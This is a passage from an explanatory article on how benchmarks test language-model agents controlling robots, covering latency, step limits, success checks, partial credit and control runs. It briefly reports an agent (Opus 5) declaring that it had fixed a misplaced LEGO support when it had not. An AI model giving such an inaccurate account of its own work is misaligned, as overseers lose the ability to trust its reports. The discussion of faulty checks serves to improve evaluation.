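ahead of the ball's position in the image. To beat the ball to this cabinet, the model has to answer in less than 4 seconds. A model that takes 3 seconds can pass, but it has to aim at least 2.5 m ahead instead of 1 m, and it needs a rough idea of how slow it is. A running clock therefore demands speed and also a longer prediction. A builder who wants only the longer prediction can slow the ball down. At 0.1 m/s it moves 2.2 m in 22 seconds, and even the slow model has a chance.

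### When the world keeps moving

*RT-Safe* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared pausing the simulated world during each model call with letting it run. Eight models steered a robot along 36 routes through simulated cities with pedestrians and traffic, once under each condition.

| | Paused | Running |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | 91.3% | 94.1% |
| Reached it without a collision, hazard or traffic violation | 19.8% | 0.7% |
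| Collisions per episode while the model was thinking | 0 | 34.3 |
| Collisions per episode while the robot was acting | 3.3 | 6.4 |

Most of the extra collisions happened while the robot was waiting for an answer. They are a safety problem, but weak evidence about whether a model can predict where a pedestrian will walk. The rise from 3.3 to 6.4 is better evidence of decisions going out of date. However, that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of outdated decisions, because the prompt for the running world also encouraged shorter moves.

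The models' ranking also changed when the world kept running while they thought. Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, had the fewest collisions in the paused world, and Anthropic's Fable had the fewest in the running one. Across the eight models, average response time multiplied by the average number of decisions accounted for 93% of the variation in collisions. When Xu and colleagues raised the models' reasoning effort above the default, collisions during movement fell slightly, from 6.4 to 5.9 per episode, while collisions during thinking rose from 34.3 to 56.1. The extra reasoning may have improved the decisions a little, but the robot stood in the crowd for longer while the model thought.

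Other tests show a smaller or less certain effect. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, cites the Embodied First Exam benchmark, on which GPT-6 Astra solved 23 of 54 tasks with moving objects when the world paused and 17 when it didn't. Slowness can't explain the 31 tasks it failed with the world paused. In *FireGround* (2026), which simulates house fires, pausing raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's average score from about 18% to 45%. But calls averaged 21 seconds in the running version and 16 in the paused one, so the model may have been unusually slow in the version where speed mattered.

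That difference also makes running time hard to reproduce. The delay depends on the network and on how busy the provider's computers are, as well as on the model. It can also grow during an episode. *OST-Bench* (2025) measured how long open-weight models took to answer questions about a scene they were exploring, and found that the time grew roughly in proportion to the length of the history they kept, while people's response times stayed about the same. In a timed test, an agent that keeps a long history therefore uses more of the available time to respond.

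The builder also has to decide what the body does during a model call. It could stand still, continue the last command or retreat to somewhere safe, and *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* notes that benchmarks rarely specify which. *DrivingBench* (2026), in which models drive a real Toyota Corolla, shows how much this can matter. The car keeps rolling until the current command expires. OpenAI's Astra typically took 4.9 seconds to issue a new motion command, and by then the car had moved about 4 m since the camera took the model's latest image. Fable took 22.2 seconds and tended to stop and go. Stopping kept the car from moving while the model worked from an old image, but it made steering harder, because the wheel takes 4.0 seconds to complete most of a turn when the car is stationary and only 1.9 seconds when it is rolling.

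### Charging for thought

Some benchmarks count thinking time as simulated time without running the simulator live. *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (Zheng et al., 2025) times each decision, then advances the simulation by the matching number of frames while the agent stands still. At 60 frames per second, a 20-second call advances it by 1,200 frames. This works with a simulator that can't run at exactly real speed, but the number of frames still depends on how quickly the provider's computers respond.

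*Realtime-Bench* (2026) avoids this by measuring time in tokens, the fragments of words that a model writes. Its token clock advances one simulated second for every 64 tokens. If a model writes 1,280 tokens before acting on the rolling ball, 20 seconds pass and the ball moves 10 m. With 128 tokens, the ball moves only 1 m. Laboratories with different computers should get the same delay for the same answer. The drawback is that the rate is the same for every model, so a small model that really produces 300 tokens a second gets no advantage from its speed.

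Pausing is usually the best default for a test of physical understanding because it removes a cause of failure unrelated to physics. But a paused score shouldn't be used to predict how a robot would do in a busy kitchen. A builder with the resources to run both versions should do so and publish the delay per decision and the age of the image each action was based on, as *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* recommends.

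### How a tight budget punishes slow agents

Even in a paused world, the agent eventually reaches some limit, such as the number of steps it may take. Suppose a puzzle takes ten successful steps, and a failed try only uses up a step. The table gives the chance of finishing for three agents whose tries succeed 90%, 70% or 50% of the time.

| Chance that a try works | Limit of 10 steps | 15 steps | 20 steps | 30 steps |
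|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 70% | 3% | 72% | 98% | over 99% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 15% | 59% | 98% |

All three agents look poor with a limit of 10 steps and excellent with 30, and only the limits in between separate them clearly. The 50% agent is clumsy, but it notices and corrects its failures, a useful ability that a 10-step limit hides almost completely. The 30-script limit in the Animal-AI arena probably hid some slow successes in the same way.

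If the agent isn't told its step limit, the builder can run one set of long episodes instead of guessing the right limit in advance. The log records the step at which each success came, so anyone can calculate what the success rate would have been with a limit of 15 or 20 steps. For puzzles that an agent could solve by trying every move, the log also shows whether successes came early or only after a long search.

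A limit in minutes favours fast models. In ten minutes, a model that takes 4.9 seconds per decision can make about 122 decisions, and one that takes 22.2 seconds can make 27. If the puzzle needs 30 decisions, the slower model fails even if it makes no mistakes. A token limit penalises long reasoning, which a model might need to predict that a stack will fall. A step limit restricts neither time nor tokens, so a model can reason at any length before each move. It therefore helps to record minutes, tokens and steps, and WorldLeague reports tokens and minutes for each task.

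Generous limits make simulation results a less reliable guide to how real robots would perform. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) found that the model could often raise its success rate in simulation by taking more steps. This was harder on real robots because of safety constraints, mechanical limits and the need to respond in real time.

### AA-Robotics-Sim: practice before the test

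Some benchmarks let agents practise first. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduces AA-Robotics-Sim v0.1, in which a language model writes and runs code to control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head.

For each task, the model gets five practice episodes in a row, each in a new scene. The harness then deletes everything except the files the model wrote, which can include notes and code. Scoring uses ten more scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. Task details, such as the melody or the height of the shelf, also change. Each scored episode starts from a fresh copy of the saved files, so the model can't carry over what it learned in earlier scored episodes.

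| Task | The episode succeeds if |
|---|---|
| Toy piano | The last keys pressed match the given melody |
| Chess | The board shows the checkmate and the hand is open |
| Abacus | The abacus shows the correct sum |
| Box to shelf | The box rests on the right shelf with the hands away |
| Dishwasher | The dish rests in the rack with the hands away |
| Laundry | Every piece is in the drum |
| Conveyor | The part is fully seated on a cart and the hand is open |
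| Pour-over coffee | At least 150 ml goes through the dripper and at most 5% spills |
| Watering plants | Every pot gets at least 60 ml and at most 20% spills |
| Navigation | The robot reaches the goal without moving a package |

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 out of 100, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 57.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 53.7. Astra fully succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Fable in 43 and Sol in 41. The rest of each score is partial credit.

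Every model passed every navigation episode, and most models played the piano melody correctly most of the time. Astra also passed every piano, abacus and conveyor episode. These three tasks and navigation account for 40 of its 61 successes, and the other 21 came from the remaining 60 episodes. Almost every model failed the dishwasher and laundry tasks. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the rack in 90 episodes, and no model finished with any items in the washing machine. Navigation and laundry therefore don't help to rank these models, and the dishwasher barely does.

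Practice lets a model find out how far the hand really moves after a command before it is scored, which removes one common excuse for failure. The test then also measures how well the model chooses what to try, keeps accurate notes and writes code that works in a different room. A score of 71.0 after practice doesn't by itself show how much the practice helped. A tester could measure that by running the same ten scenes with no saved files. A tester could also give Sol the files that Astra wrote. If Sol then scored about as well as Astra, most of the gap between them would come from what they learned in practice rather than from how they behaved in the test.

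Shared files also make the results less certain than 100 episodes would suggest, because all ten scored episodes of a task depend on the same practice session. The model will probably pass all ten if it happened to write a good program for the abacus, but it may fail all ten if it saved a false conclusion, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in BuilderBench. To measure this kind of luck, a tester has to repeat the practice from the start.

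Practice can also teach an agent a rule of thumb instead of how the puzzle works. Suppose every practice box in the sliding-and-tipping puzzle is 40 cm wide with a friction coefficient of 0.4. The agent tries a few heights and writes down "push at 40 cm", which works for every box of that kind. The rule fails on a box half as wide, which tips when pushed above 25 cm. An agent that had worked out why the first boxes slid would push lower. The test scenes should therefore vary the property that decides the outcome, not just the lighting or furniture.

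### One model in several harnesses

The harness enforces all these rules. *Words to World* shows how much the harness's design can matter by running the same models on its benchmark, W2W-Bench, in several general-purpose agent programs, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

The appendices describe mostly simulations, although the abstract describes real robot arms, cameras and sensors. Photographing documents, scanning objects, playing tabletop games and two kinds of LEGO construction take place in simulated scenes, mostly in MuJoCo. The smart home and biology laboratory tasks have their own simulators, and the object-recognition and product-video tasks use rendered 3D models. The remaining two of the 11 task families use scanned documents and recorded patient data, respectively, with no simulated scene.

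The table gives Claude Opus 5's scores on four of the tasks, in per cent.

| | Claude Code | Pi | Hermes | Factory Droid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart home | 93.6 | 91.2 | 75.4 | 45.1 |
| Building a given LEGO structure | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Designing a LEGO structure for a purpose | 50 | 70 | 40 | 70 |
| Scanning an object | 63.1 | 63.2 | 63.4 | 63.0 |

On the smart home task, Opus 5 scored less than half as much in Factory Droid as in Claude Code. Four models running in Pi scored between 88% and 99% on the same task, so the choice of harness made a bigger difference than the choice among those models. Some failures were clearly due to software faults or missing actions. Request errors interrupted some runs in Pi, and agents in Hermes sometimes never set up the scheduled actions that the task required.

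No harness was best at everything. GPT-6 Astra built 50% of the LEGO structures in Codex and 10% in Pi, but it scored 62.7% on scanning in Codex and 77.9% in Pi. The LEGO figures are uncertain because some may rest on few attempts. The set has 20 structures, but some systems scored 12.5% or 11.1%, which is impossible with 20 attempts, so at least some of them must have attempted fewer. If Astra made only ten attempts in each harness, it succeeded five times in Codex and once in Pi.

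The smart home also has deadlines in simulated time, such as bringing a room to a certain temperature by a given hour. In 15 tasks with timing requirements, Opus 5 in Claude Code met every requirement in ten tasks, and GPT-6 Astra in Codex did so in eight. Agents often scheduled an action correctly but didn't get the room into the required range in time. Pausing the clock during model calls wouldn't fix this, because the agent has to predict how long the heating will take and then check.

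### Who decides that the task is finished

In the key-and-door room, the simulator ended the episode as soon as the door was open far enough. This rule is simple, but it means an agent can pass without noticing that it has succeeded. An agent can also pass by accident if a wobbling block meets the success condition for an instant before it falls.

The alternative is to make the agent declare that it has finished. In W2W-Bench's LEGO tasks, the agent inspects its work, then either declares the structure complete or describes what is wrong. So the test also covers checking the result, as it did in RoboARCade. In one case, the supporting bricks had shifted by about 7 cm, but Opus 5 declared that it had fixed the problem and planned its next placement at the old position.

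In the object-recognition task, models could look at a partly hidden object from as many sides as they needed, but they stopped too early on hard objects and looked at easy ones for longer than necessary. *Words to World* found no significant link between how much of the object was hidden and how many steps the models took.

A benchmark builder can record both when the goal predicate first held and the state of the room when the agent said it was done. HumanCLAW's results for GPT-5.5 showed that continuing to act after reaching the goal is a different problem from never reaching it.

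Harnesses sometimes stop an episode early to save time, and this can penalise clumsiness more than the builder expects. In W2W-Bench's tabletop games, three failed attempts in a row end the game. If each attempt to move a card fails 20% of the time, independently of the others, a given move has a 0.8% chance of failing three times in a row. At that rate, about a third of 50-move games would end early, however good the agent's strategy.

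### What a run costs

Long budgets and repeated practice cost money. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, put the cost of controlling a real two-armed robot with GPT-6 Astra at about $5 per episode. At that price, AA-Robotics-Sim's schedule of 15 episodes for each of ten tasks, or 150 episodes per model, would cost about $750. Running the practice three times to measure the effect of luck would cost about $2,250.

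Time can be the tighter limit. An episode of 100 decisions at 21 seconds each takes 35 minutes, and running 150 of them one after another would take more than three and a half days. Two of Huang and colleagues' block-in-box attempts each took over three hours. Simulated episodes can run in parallel on many computers, a large advantage over a real robot, but this doesn't reduce the cost of using the model.

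Failed episodes tend to cost the most because an agent that never finishes usually runs until the limit. Doubling the limit could therefore nearly double the cost of testing a weak agent while hardly changing the cost of testing a strong one. Stopping the weak agent early saves money, but testers then can't tell whether it was incapable or only slow.

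## Scoring an episode

When an episode ends, a program checks whether the agent has solved the puzzle. It can read the exact position, speed and contacts of every object from the simulator rather than estimating them from images. But the benchmark's builder first has to turn an instruction such as "put the box on the shelf" into conditions on those values, and can easily leave one out.

### From an instruction to a predicate

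The obvious predicate for this instruction, that the box touches the shelf, is too weak because an agent could satisfy it by resting one edge of the box on the shelf and never letting go. The table shows how to improve the predicate by adding one condition at a time.

| Condition | Bad result that it rules out |
|---|---|
| The box touches the top of the shelf | Holding the box in the air above the shelf |
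| The shelf carries the box's weight, and the hand doesn't touch the box | Touching the shelf with a box that the hand still holds |
| Both conditions hold for one second, and the box hardly moves | A box that slides off or topples a moment later |
| The vase on the shelf is where it was before | Sweeping the vase onto the floor to make room |
| The agent wiped the shelf before the box arrived (if the instruction asks for this) | Wiping around the box afterwards |

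The last condition concerns order, so the program needs a log of events as well as the state of the room.

Builders also have to choose numerical limits. In *MolmoB0T* (2026), which trains robot policies in simulation, putting an object into a container counts as a success if the container supports at least half the object's weight and hasn't moved more than 10 cm or turned more than 45 degrees. As written, this rule lets the robot's hand carry the other half of the weight.

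WorldLeague, the set of 60 household tasks, is stricter about inserting objects into containers. The object has to stay below 2 cm per second, and turn by less than about 6 degrees per second, for half a second. The robot's hands must be empty and at least 2 cm away. The duration is necessary because even a ball thrown straight up moves slower than 2 cm per second for about four milliseconds at the top of its flight.

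### Checks that give the wrong verdict

In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited the success checks of 142 tasks in three benchmarks for robot policies. In one task, the robot has to place a computer mouse on a stand. The check required the mouse to be within 3 cm of the stand horizontally and the grippers to have received a command to open. It did not test the mouse's height or whether the mouse touched the stand. When a test script held the mouse 21 cm above the stand and sent the command, the episode ended in success before the grippers had released the mouse.

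The audit found 61 faults in 49 of the tasks.

| | RoboTwin 2.0 | RoboCasa365 | RoboDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults that pass a failed attempt | 20 | 17 | 3 |
| Faults that fail a successful attempt | 11 | 1 | 9 |

RoboCasa365 counted a straw lying across the rim of a cup as inside the cup. RoboDojo rejected a figure 8 rotated by half a turn, although it looks the same either way up. One RoboTwin task accepted a stack of three blocks because each pair was within the permitted overhang, but the stack was falling 60 milliseconds later. An agent would make the same mistake in the three-block puzzle if it checked each pair of blocks and ignored their combined centre of mass.

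A robot may not have released an object even when its fingers are open. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) looked for objects that kept moving with the gripper after it had opened, and flagged 179 of 4,800 episodes in the RoboLab benchmark. In 10 of the 20 flagged clips that the researchers watched, the object had stuck to the gripper or passed through it.

Song and colleagues therefore repaired the checks by measuring contact forces instead of commands, matching the conditions to the instruction, and requiring success to last for one second. They then rescored the same recorded attempts. On the bell-pressing task, the success rate of X-VLA, a vision-language-action model, fell from 95% to 20% because its gripper had often stopped above the bell.

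The effect on whole benchmarks was smaller. Across all 50 RoboTwin tasks, the scores of five policies fell by 2.7 to 3.9 percentage points. The largest change was on RoboDojo, where a policy called VPP rose from 30.0% to 39.1%. But that difference is ten episodes out of 110, all on tasks the audit had already found faulty. None of the three rankings changed.

Some of the wrongly passed attempts would have succeeded anyway. In ten of the RoboTwin faults, the check reported success while the robot still held the object. When Song and colleagues let those ten test cases continue, every object ended up in the right place. The original benchmark stopped too early to show whether the robot would let go, so it is safer to keep the simulation running for another second or two before scoring the attempt.

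A check on where an object ends up can also leave out how it got there. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Faster and Better?*, describe a robot that was supposed to pick up a bottle and drop it into a bin, but instead knocked it off the table, and the bottle rolled into the area that counted as the bin. When they required the gripper to be above the bin shortly before the bottle fell, the score of a sped-up version of the policy dropped from 28% to 22%, below the original policy's 24%. That requirement is fair because the instruction said to pick the bottle up. If it had only said to get the bottle into the bin, rolling it there on purpose would have been a valid solution, and perhaps better evidence of physical understanding.

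Builders usually test a check by running a scripted solution, which shows only that one correct attempt passes. They should also try incomplete attempts and unusual correct ones. Song and colleagues automated this with a language model that compared each instruction with the code of its check and wrote scripts to create situations where the two might not match. A second model then judged pictures of the result without seeing the code. This cost $0.78 and took 18 minutes per task. Two people confirmed all 61 faults the audit found, but it doesn't measure how many it missed.

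### Success, partial credit and process measures

Even a correct success check gives very different attempts the same result. Here are four invented attempts at the three-block tower, in which the agent chooses the order of the blocks and the tower stands only in some orders.

| What happened | Success | Blocks in place at the end | First order chosen would stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds a standing tower at once | Yes | 3 of 3 | Yes |
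| Builds one after four collapses | Yes | 3 of 3 | No |
| Chooses a good order but drops the last block | No | 2 of 3 | Yes |
| Chooses a bad order and runs out of steps before the last block | No | 2 of 3 | No |

All-or-nothing success counts only finished towers, which is what matters to someone who wants a tower, while partial credit also gives points for getting close. The last column separates the agents that predicted the balance from those that didn't, which neither of these scores does. It is a process measure, meaning that it scores something the agent did along the way.

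Partial credit depends heavily on what the builder counts. *LIBERO-Industry* (2026), a benchmark of factory tasks, reports success along with two kinds of partial credit:

$$\text{PCR}_T = \frac{\text{target pieces moved}}{\text{all target pieces}}, \qquad \text{PCR}_S = \frac{\text{pieces correctly in place}}{\text{target pieces} + \text{pieces already there}}.$$

Suppose a robot has to add four pieces to a tray that already holds six. It adds three but knocks two of the original six out of place. Its first score is the share of the four new pieces that it added, which is 3/4, or 75%, and doesn't count the two it displaced. Its second score is the share of all ten pieces in place at the end, which is 7/10, or 70%. A robot that does nothing would score 60% on the second measure, so the second score is hard to interpret without the first.

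EscapeCraft's prop gain is also a kind of partial credit, and its grab success rate is a process measure. *RoboEval* (Wang, Ung and colleagues, 2025) measures efficiency, coordination and safety on eight two-armed tasks, and uses these measures to distinguish policies with similar success rates. Such measures can reward the wrong behavior when used alone. An agent that never moves has no collisions, and an agent that makes a test push before committing to an action scores lower on efficiency than one that guesses correctly.

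Measures based on the simulator's state also take work to build. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) argues that they need new rules for each task and don't transfer to real robots. It uses a model to score the video instead. This is more convenient, but such judges also make mistakes. Song and colleagues cite a test in which the best judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

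### WorldLeague: progress and success side by side

Zhou and colleagues published WorldLeague in November 2026 with results for 13 systems. Eight are multimodal models that move a two-armed robot with short motions and grasp commands. The other five are robot policies with their own controls. Each system had one attempt at each task, and the simulation kept running while the models computed their next actions.

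The tasks fall into three tracks, each with two dimensions. In WorldSeek the robot explores, in WorldShape it rearranges objects, and in WorldShift it responds to changes. The last three columns show how many tasks were completed by Claude Fable 5.2, by GPT-6.1 Sol, and by at least one of the 13 systems.

| Track | Dimension | Example | Tasks | Fable | Sol | Any |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorldSeek | Navigation | Visit six rooms in order and collect items | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
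| | Grounding | Find an object from its reflection | 17 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| WorldShape | Geometry | Fit a cutting board into a narrow slot | 17 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| | Physical reasoning | Stack a board and two boxes so that they stay up | 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| WorldShift | Memory | Deliver whichever object has changed | 8 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| | Constraints | Clear a work area again when an obstruction returns | 6 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
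| All | | | 60 | 13 | 9 | 17 |

Each task has a list of $m$ goal items. Item $j$ earns credit $p_j$ between 0 and 1, and the condition $G_j$ is true if the agent fully meets it. A task can also have constraints $C$, such as leaving certain objects undisturbed. The Interactive Score $I$ and physical success $S$ are then

$$I = \frac{100}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} p_j, \qquad S = \prod_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[G_j]\,\prod_{C}\mathbf{1}[C].$$

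The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, so one unmet condition makes $S$ zero. In task T38, the robot inspects nine food items before learning which to deliver.

| Goal item | Fable | Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished the inspection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reached the later request | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chose the requested items | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Delivered all of them | 1 | 0 | 0 |
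| **Interactive Score** | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| **Physical success** | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For Sol, $I = \tfrac{100}{4}(1+1+0+0) = 50$ and $S = 1 \times 1 \times 0 \times 0 = 0$. It earned the 50 points by looking at everything, but it delivered nothing that counted. An agent that chose the right items but dropped one would have earned 75.

An agent that meets every goal item still fails if it breaks a constraint. This happened in one of the 775 episodes, when Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 100 on a memory task but broke a constraint.

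Fable had the highest average Interactive Score, 28.58 out of 100. It completed 13 tasks, made partial progress on 12 and scored zero on 35. Sol scored 22.28 and Astra 20.06. The best robot policy, GR00T N1.5, scored 8.79.

Some of this credit took almost no work to earn. On three tasks involving mirrors, all eight multimodal models earned a third of the points because the selected object was at its destination. Only Fable met the other two conditions, and it did so on only one of the tasks. On another task, all eight earned a third of the points because the objects were the right distance apart, though none put anything on the tray as asked. These objects may well have been in the right places from the start. Together with one task whose goal was already met at the start, these tasks add at least 3.9 points to every model's average score, and the weakest of the eight scored only 4.64 overall.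 Benchmark builders can measure how many points require no action by scoring a program that does nothing.

All 13 systems scored zero on six of the seven physical reasoning tasks. Sol completed the seventh, a tower task, by stacking a cookie box on a chopping board and a shoe box on top. In another run of that task, Sol needed 12 attempts to grasp the cookie box and ran out of decisions before touching the shoe box. The low scores are weak evidence about prediction, though. Three of the failed tasks require the robot to run trials with several objects and then choose one based on the results, and no multimodal model completed the trials.

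### Right answers and failed tasks

After each episode, Zhou and colleagues also asked the multimodal models questions about the original scene, the final scene or what had happened in between. The model answered every question correctly in 347 of 480 episodes, but in 249 of those (72%) it had earned no physical credit.

Of all 480 episodes, 76% earned no credit. The share was 72% among episodes with no wrong answers and 88% (117 of 133) among those with at least one. Because the 72% is close to the overall rate, it mostly reflects how hard the tasks were and doesn't show that the models understand the tasks but can't carry them out. Correct answers and physical progress went together somewhat, perhaps partly because the stronger models did better at both.

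Many of the questions also test memory or description. On one of the tasks with physical trials, Sol answered that no object had completed a valid trial, which was correct because Sol had failed the task. Qwen3.8-27B gave no valid command in 70% of its decisions, yet it had the highest score on questions about the final scene, at 96%. This is presumably because a room is easy to describe when hardly anything in it has moved.

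The reverse also happened. After building its stable tower, Sol gave the wrong answer when asked which order would be the most stable. Several orders may produce a tower that stands, and the robot needed only one of them, so a single standing tower is weak evidence that Sol can compare the stability of different orders.

*IMBench* (Maurya, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested understanding more directly. Each of its 35 tasks depends on a physical fact. For example, a robot can't grasp a thin plate lying flat on a table until it slides the plate over the edge. GPT-5.5 scored 74% for identifying such constraints and about 70% for its plans, according to human graders. It scored 11% when it had to carry out 16 of the tasks with a simulated robot, and 19% when it also received the objects' exact positions.

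The model knocked over the dominoes every time, the only task it completed so reliably, and one where it could correct an inaccurate push. It never succeeded on tasks that required precise alignment or timing. Poor control was clearly a large part of the problem, but poor physical judgment may have contributed. A grader can approve the plan "slide the plate to the edge, then grasp it" even if the model can't predict how far the plate can slide before it falls.

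A model's answers are more informative if it gives them before it acts. On 12 WorldLeague tasks, Zhou and colleagues asked Sol a question about the scene before its first action. Sol completed three of the six tasks where it answered correctly and two of the six where it answered incorrectly, but 12 tasks are far too few to show a connection. It would be better to ask about the decision that determines the result, such as the order in which the agent plans to stack the three blocks. A script could then build the tower in that order, and if the tower stands but the agent can't build it, the problem is control.

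### ROAM-Bench: did the agent see enough to know?

An agent can also answer correctly without good reason to believe its answer. *ROAM-Bench* (Ran, Mo and colleagues, 2026) checks for this in 250 tasks across 27 furnished environments. The tasks include counting objects, comparing distances and moving objects. To count the mugs in a home, for instance, an agent has to search every room and open the cupboard that hides one.

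The program makes three checks:

- **Outcome ($A$):** the answer or final arrangement is correct.
- **Required evidence ($N$):** the agent saw the necessary objects, searched the necessary places and carried out the necessary actions.
- **Stronger evidence ($S$, unrelated to WorldLeague's $S$):** $N$ holds, and the agent also had clear enough views to work out the answer, or the moved object really rests on its destination.

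Strict success is $T = A \times N$, so the agent must be right ($A$) and must have made the required observations ($N$). The last column below shows how often the result was wrong even though the episode passed the stronger check.

| | Correct ($A$) | Strict success ($T$) | Wrong despite stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (100 tasks) | 84% | 84% | 4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 73% | 69% | 16% |
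| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59% | 47% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 40% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 44% | 32% | 40% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 44% | 28% | 46% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34% | 19% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 19% | 10% | 73% |

Across the seven models, agents reached the correct result without the required evidence in 206 of 1,750 episodes. In one of these, GPT-6.1 Sol correctly reported six mirrors after seeing only five. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 6 of 17 questions about which object was nearer, but never saw all the objects it was comparing.

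The total overstates the problem, however. In 106 of the 206 cases, the agent had to find two landmarks and then give the direction of its starting point. It could work out the direction from its own recorded movements, so an agent that answered correctly without finding the landmarks had skipped part of the task rather than made a lucky guess. Excluding that type of task, 100 of 1,540 episodes (6.5%) had a correct result without the required evidence.

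The opposite failure was more common. Opus 5.5 got the wrong result in 45 of the 132 episodes in which it passed the stronger check. To find out why, Ran and colleagues gave the models better information before they answered 139 of the questions.

| What the models received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Their original episode | 45% |
| The same, plus the relevant images they had already seen | 49% |
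| The same, plus views of the objects from other episodes | 58% |
| A complete set of views instead of their own exploration | 65% |
| The complete set, plus depth and camera positions | 78% |

Reminding the models of what they had seen helped only a little. Showing them what they had missed helped more, and so did adding measurements. Poor searching and poor spatial judgment therefore both contributed to the models' failures, though the sets of images also differed in size and in how they were selected.

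Moving objects was the weakest group for six of the seven models, and the program's log shows that most failures involved choosing the wrong object. In 210 attempts, the agents picked up a correct object 94 times, put it at the destination 56 times and left it properly supported 40 times. In 102 of the 116 attempts without a correct pickup, they picked up the wrong object and never corrected the mistake.

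The evidence checks seem reliable. A person who reviewed 200 episodes without seeing the automatic verdicts agreed with 97% of them on required evidence and 93% on stronger evidence. The error limits for numerical answers are loose, since an estimated distance can be off by 2 m or 20%, whichever is greater. But halving the limits for distances, areas and gaps lowered strict success by at most four percentage points and did not change the models' ranking.

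The program can identify an answer that lacked support in the images, but it can't determine whether the agent used the evidence it received. It counts an object as seen if the object is visible enough in an image given to the model, even if the model never noticed it.

A puzzle about physical properties could use the same kind of check. Suppose two boxes look identical, and the agent has to put the lighter one on a weak shelf. If the program requires the agent to lift or push both boxes before choosing, a blind guess no longer counts. The agent could still lift both and then guess, and detecting that would take several pairs of boxes.

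## Finding out what caused a pass or a fail

An agent that puts the lighter box on the weak shelf may have compared the boxes' weights or guessed. If it chooses the wrong box, it may not understand weight, or it may have forgotten how the first box moved. Testers can't tell which explanation is right from the score alone, so they use controls. A control is another run of the same task with one thing changed, such as the agent, what it sees or how its commands are carried out.

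| Rival explanation of a pass | Control | Result that supports the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The goal already held at the start | An agent that does nothing | It passes too |
| Luck | Repeat runs, and an agent that acts at random | The agent fails next time, or the random agent passes about as often |
| Trial and error | A program that tries every command in turn | It passes about as often |
| Clues in the text | The same agent without images | Its success rate barely falls |
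| A memorised layout | The same puzzle with the objects moved | Its success rate falls sharply |
| Help from the interface | A program that gives the same commands with arbitrary settings | It passes about as often |
| A simulator fault | A replay of the episode with stricter checks | The replay fails |

| Rival explanation of a fail | Control | Result that supports the explanation |
|---|---|---|
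| An unsolvable or confusing task | A person using the same images, commands and budget | The person fails too |
| Poor sight | The same agent, given the true state of the room as text | It passes |
| Clumsy control | A script that carries out the agent's plan perfectly | The plan works |
| Lost memory | The same agent with a full record of what it saw and did | It passes |
| Short budget | More steps | It passes later |

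If an agent still fails when given the true state, perfect execution, a full record and plenty of steps, poor physical understanding becomes a much more likely cause. Benchmarks rarely include all of these controls. Berman and colleagues approximated perfect execution by giving the same models several levels of control over a robot, but a trained policy also makes its own decisions.

The human control matters because some recorded failures aren't the agent's fault. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) traced seven of the failures it audited (4.7%) to broken tasks, including some that relied on search engines that no longer worked.

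### The agent that does nothing

The simplest control is a program that ends the episode without acting. Such a program would pass WorldLeague's task T52, in which an object has to be inside a container and is already there when the episode starts. All eight multimodal models passed T52. For two of them, Gemini-Decision-1 and Jev, it was the only success in 60 tasks, so neither showed that it could bring about any of the goals.

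Zhou and colleagues disclose this and call T52 a control, but they count it in the models' headline results. Without T52, Claude Fable 5.2 falls from 13 of 60 tasks to 12 of 59, and GPT-6.1 Sol from 9 of 60 to 8 of 59. T52 also accounts for 8 of the 41 successful episodes by multimodal models.

The same fault can inflate a score much more. τ-bench tests customer-service agents, mainly by checking the final state of a database. In some tasks, the customer asks for a refund that the rules forbid, so the database should stay unchanged. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), an agent that did nothing scored 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found 5 such tasks among the 115 in the retail set.

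If a simulated room's only goal is to keep something as it is, such as a tower standing, an agent can pass by doing nothing. The builder can prevent this by also requiring a change, such as removing a book from under the tower.

### Random agents and fixed rules

A random agent shows how much an agent can score without making sensible decisions. *CogArena* (2026), which puts multimodal agents through interactive psychology experiments, ran each task ten times with a script that pressed random valid keys. The script averaged 31.3 overall, partly because it got credit for reaching the end of each experiment, so a model's score of 35 would have been very little evidence of ability. After an earlier run, *CogArena* had already tightened, replaced or dropped four checks that random key presses passed too easily.

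A fixed rule can do much better than random choice. In the tall-box puzzle, a program that always pushes near the floor gets the key every time, while one that pushes at a random height succeeds about 42% of the time. A tester who ran only the random program might take an agent's 95% success rate as evidence that it understands tipping. To check whether the agent is just pushing low every time, the builder can add rooms where the box has to tip over, for instance to serve as a step.

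### Probing an agent with a lockbox

In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock change what a model observes and infer from the changes in its behaviour how it solves a puzzle. The puzzle is a lockbox, a wooden panel with two sliding bars and two rotating parts that block one another. Each of the four has two positions. The model names a part, and a real robot arm tries to move it. The model succeeds if it moves the leftmost part within 20 steps.

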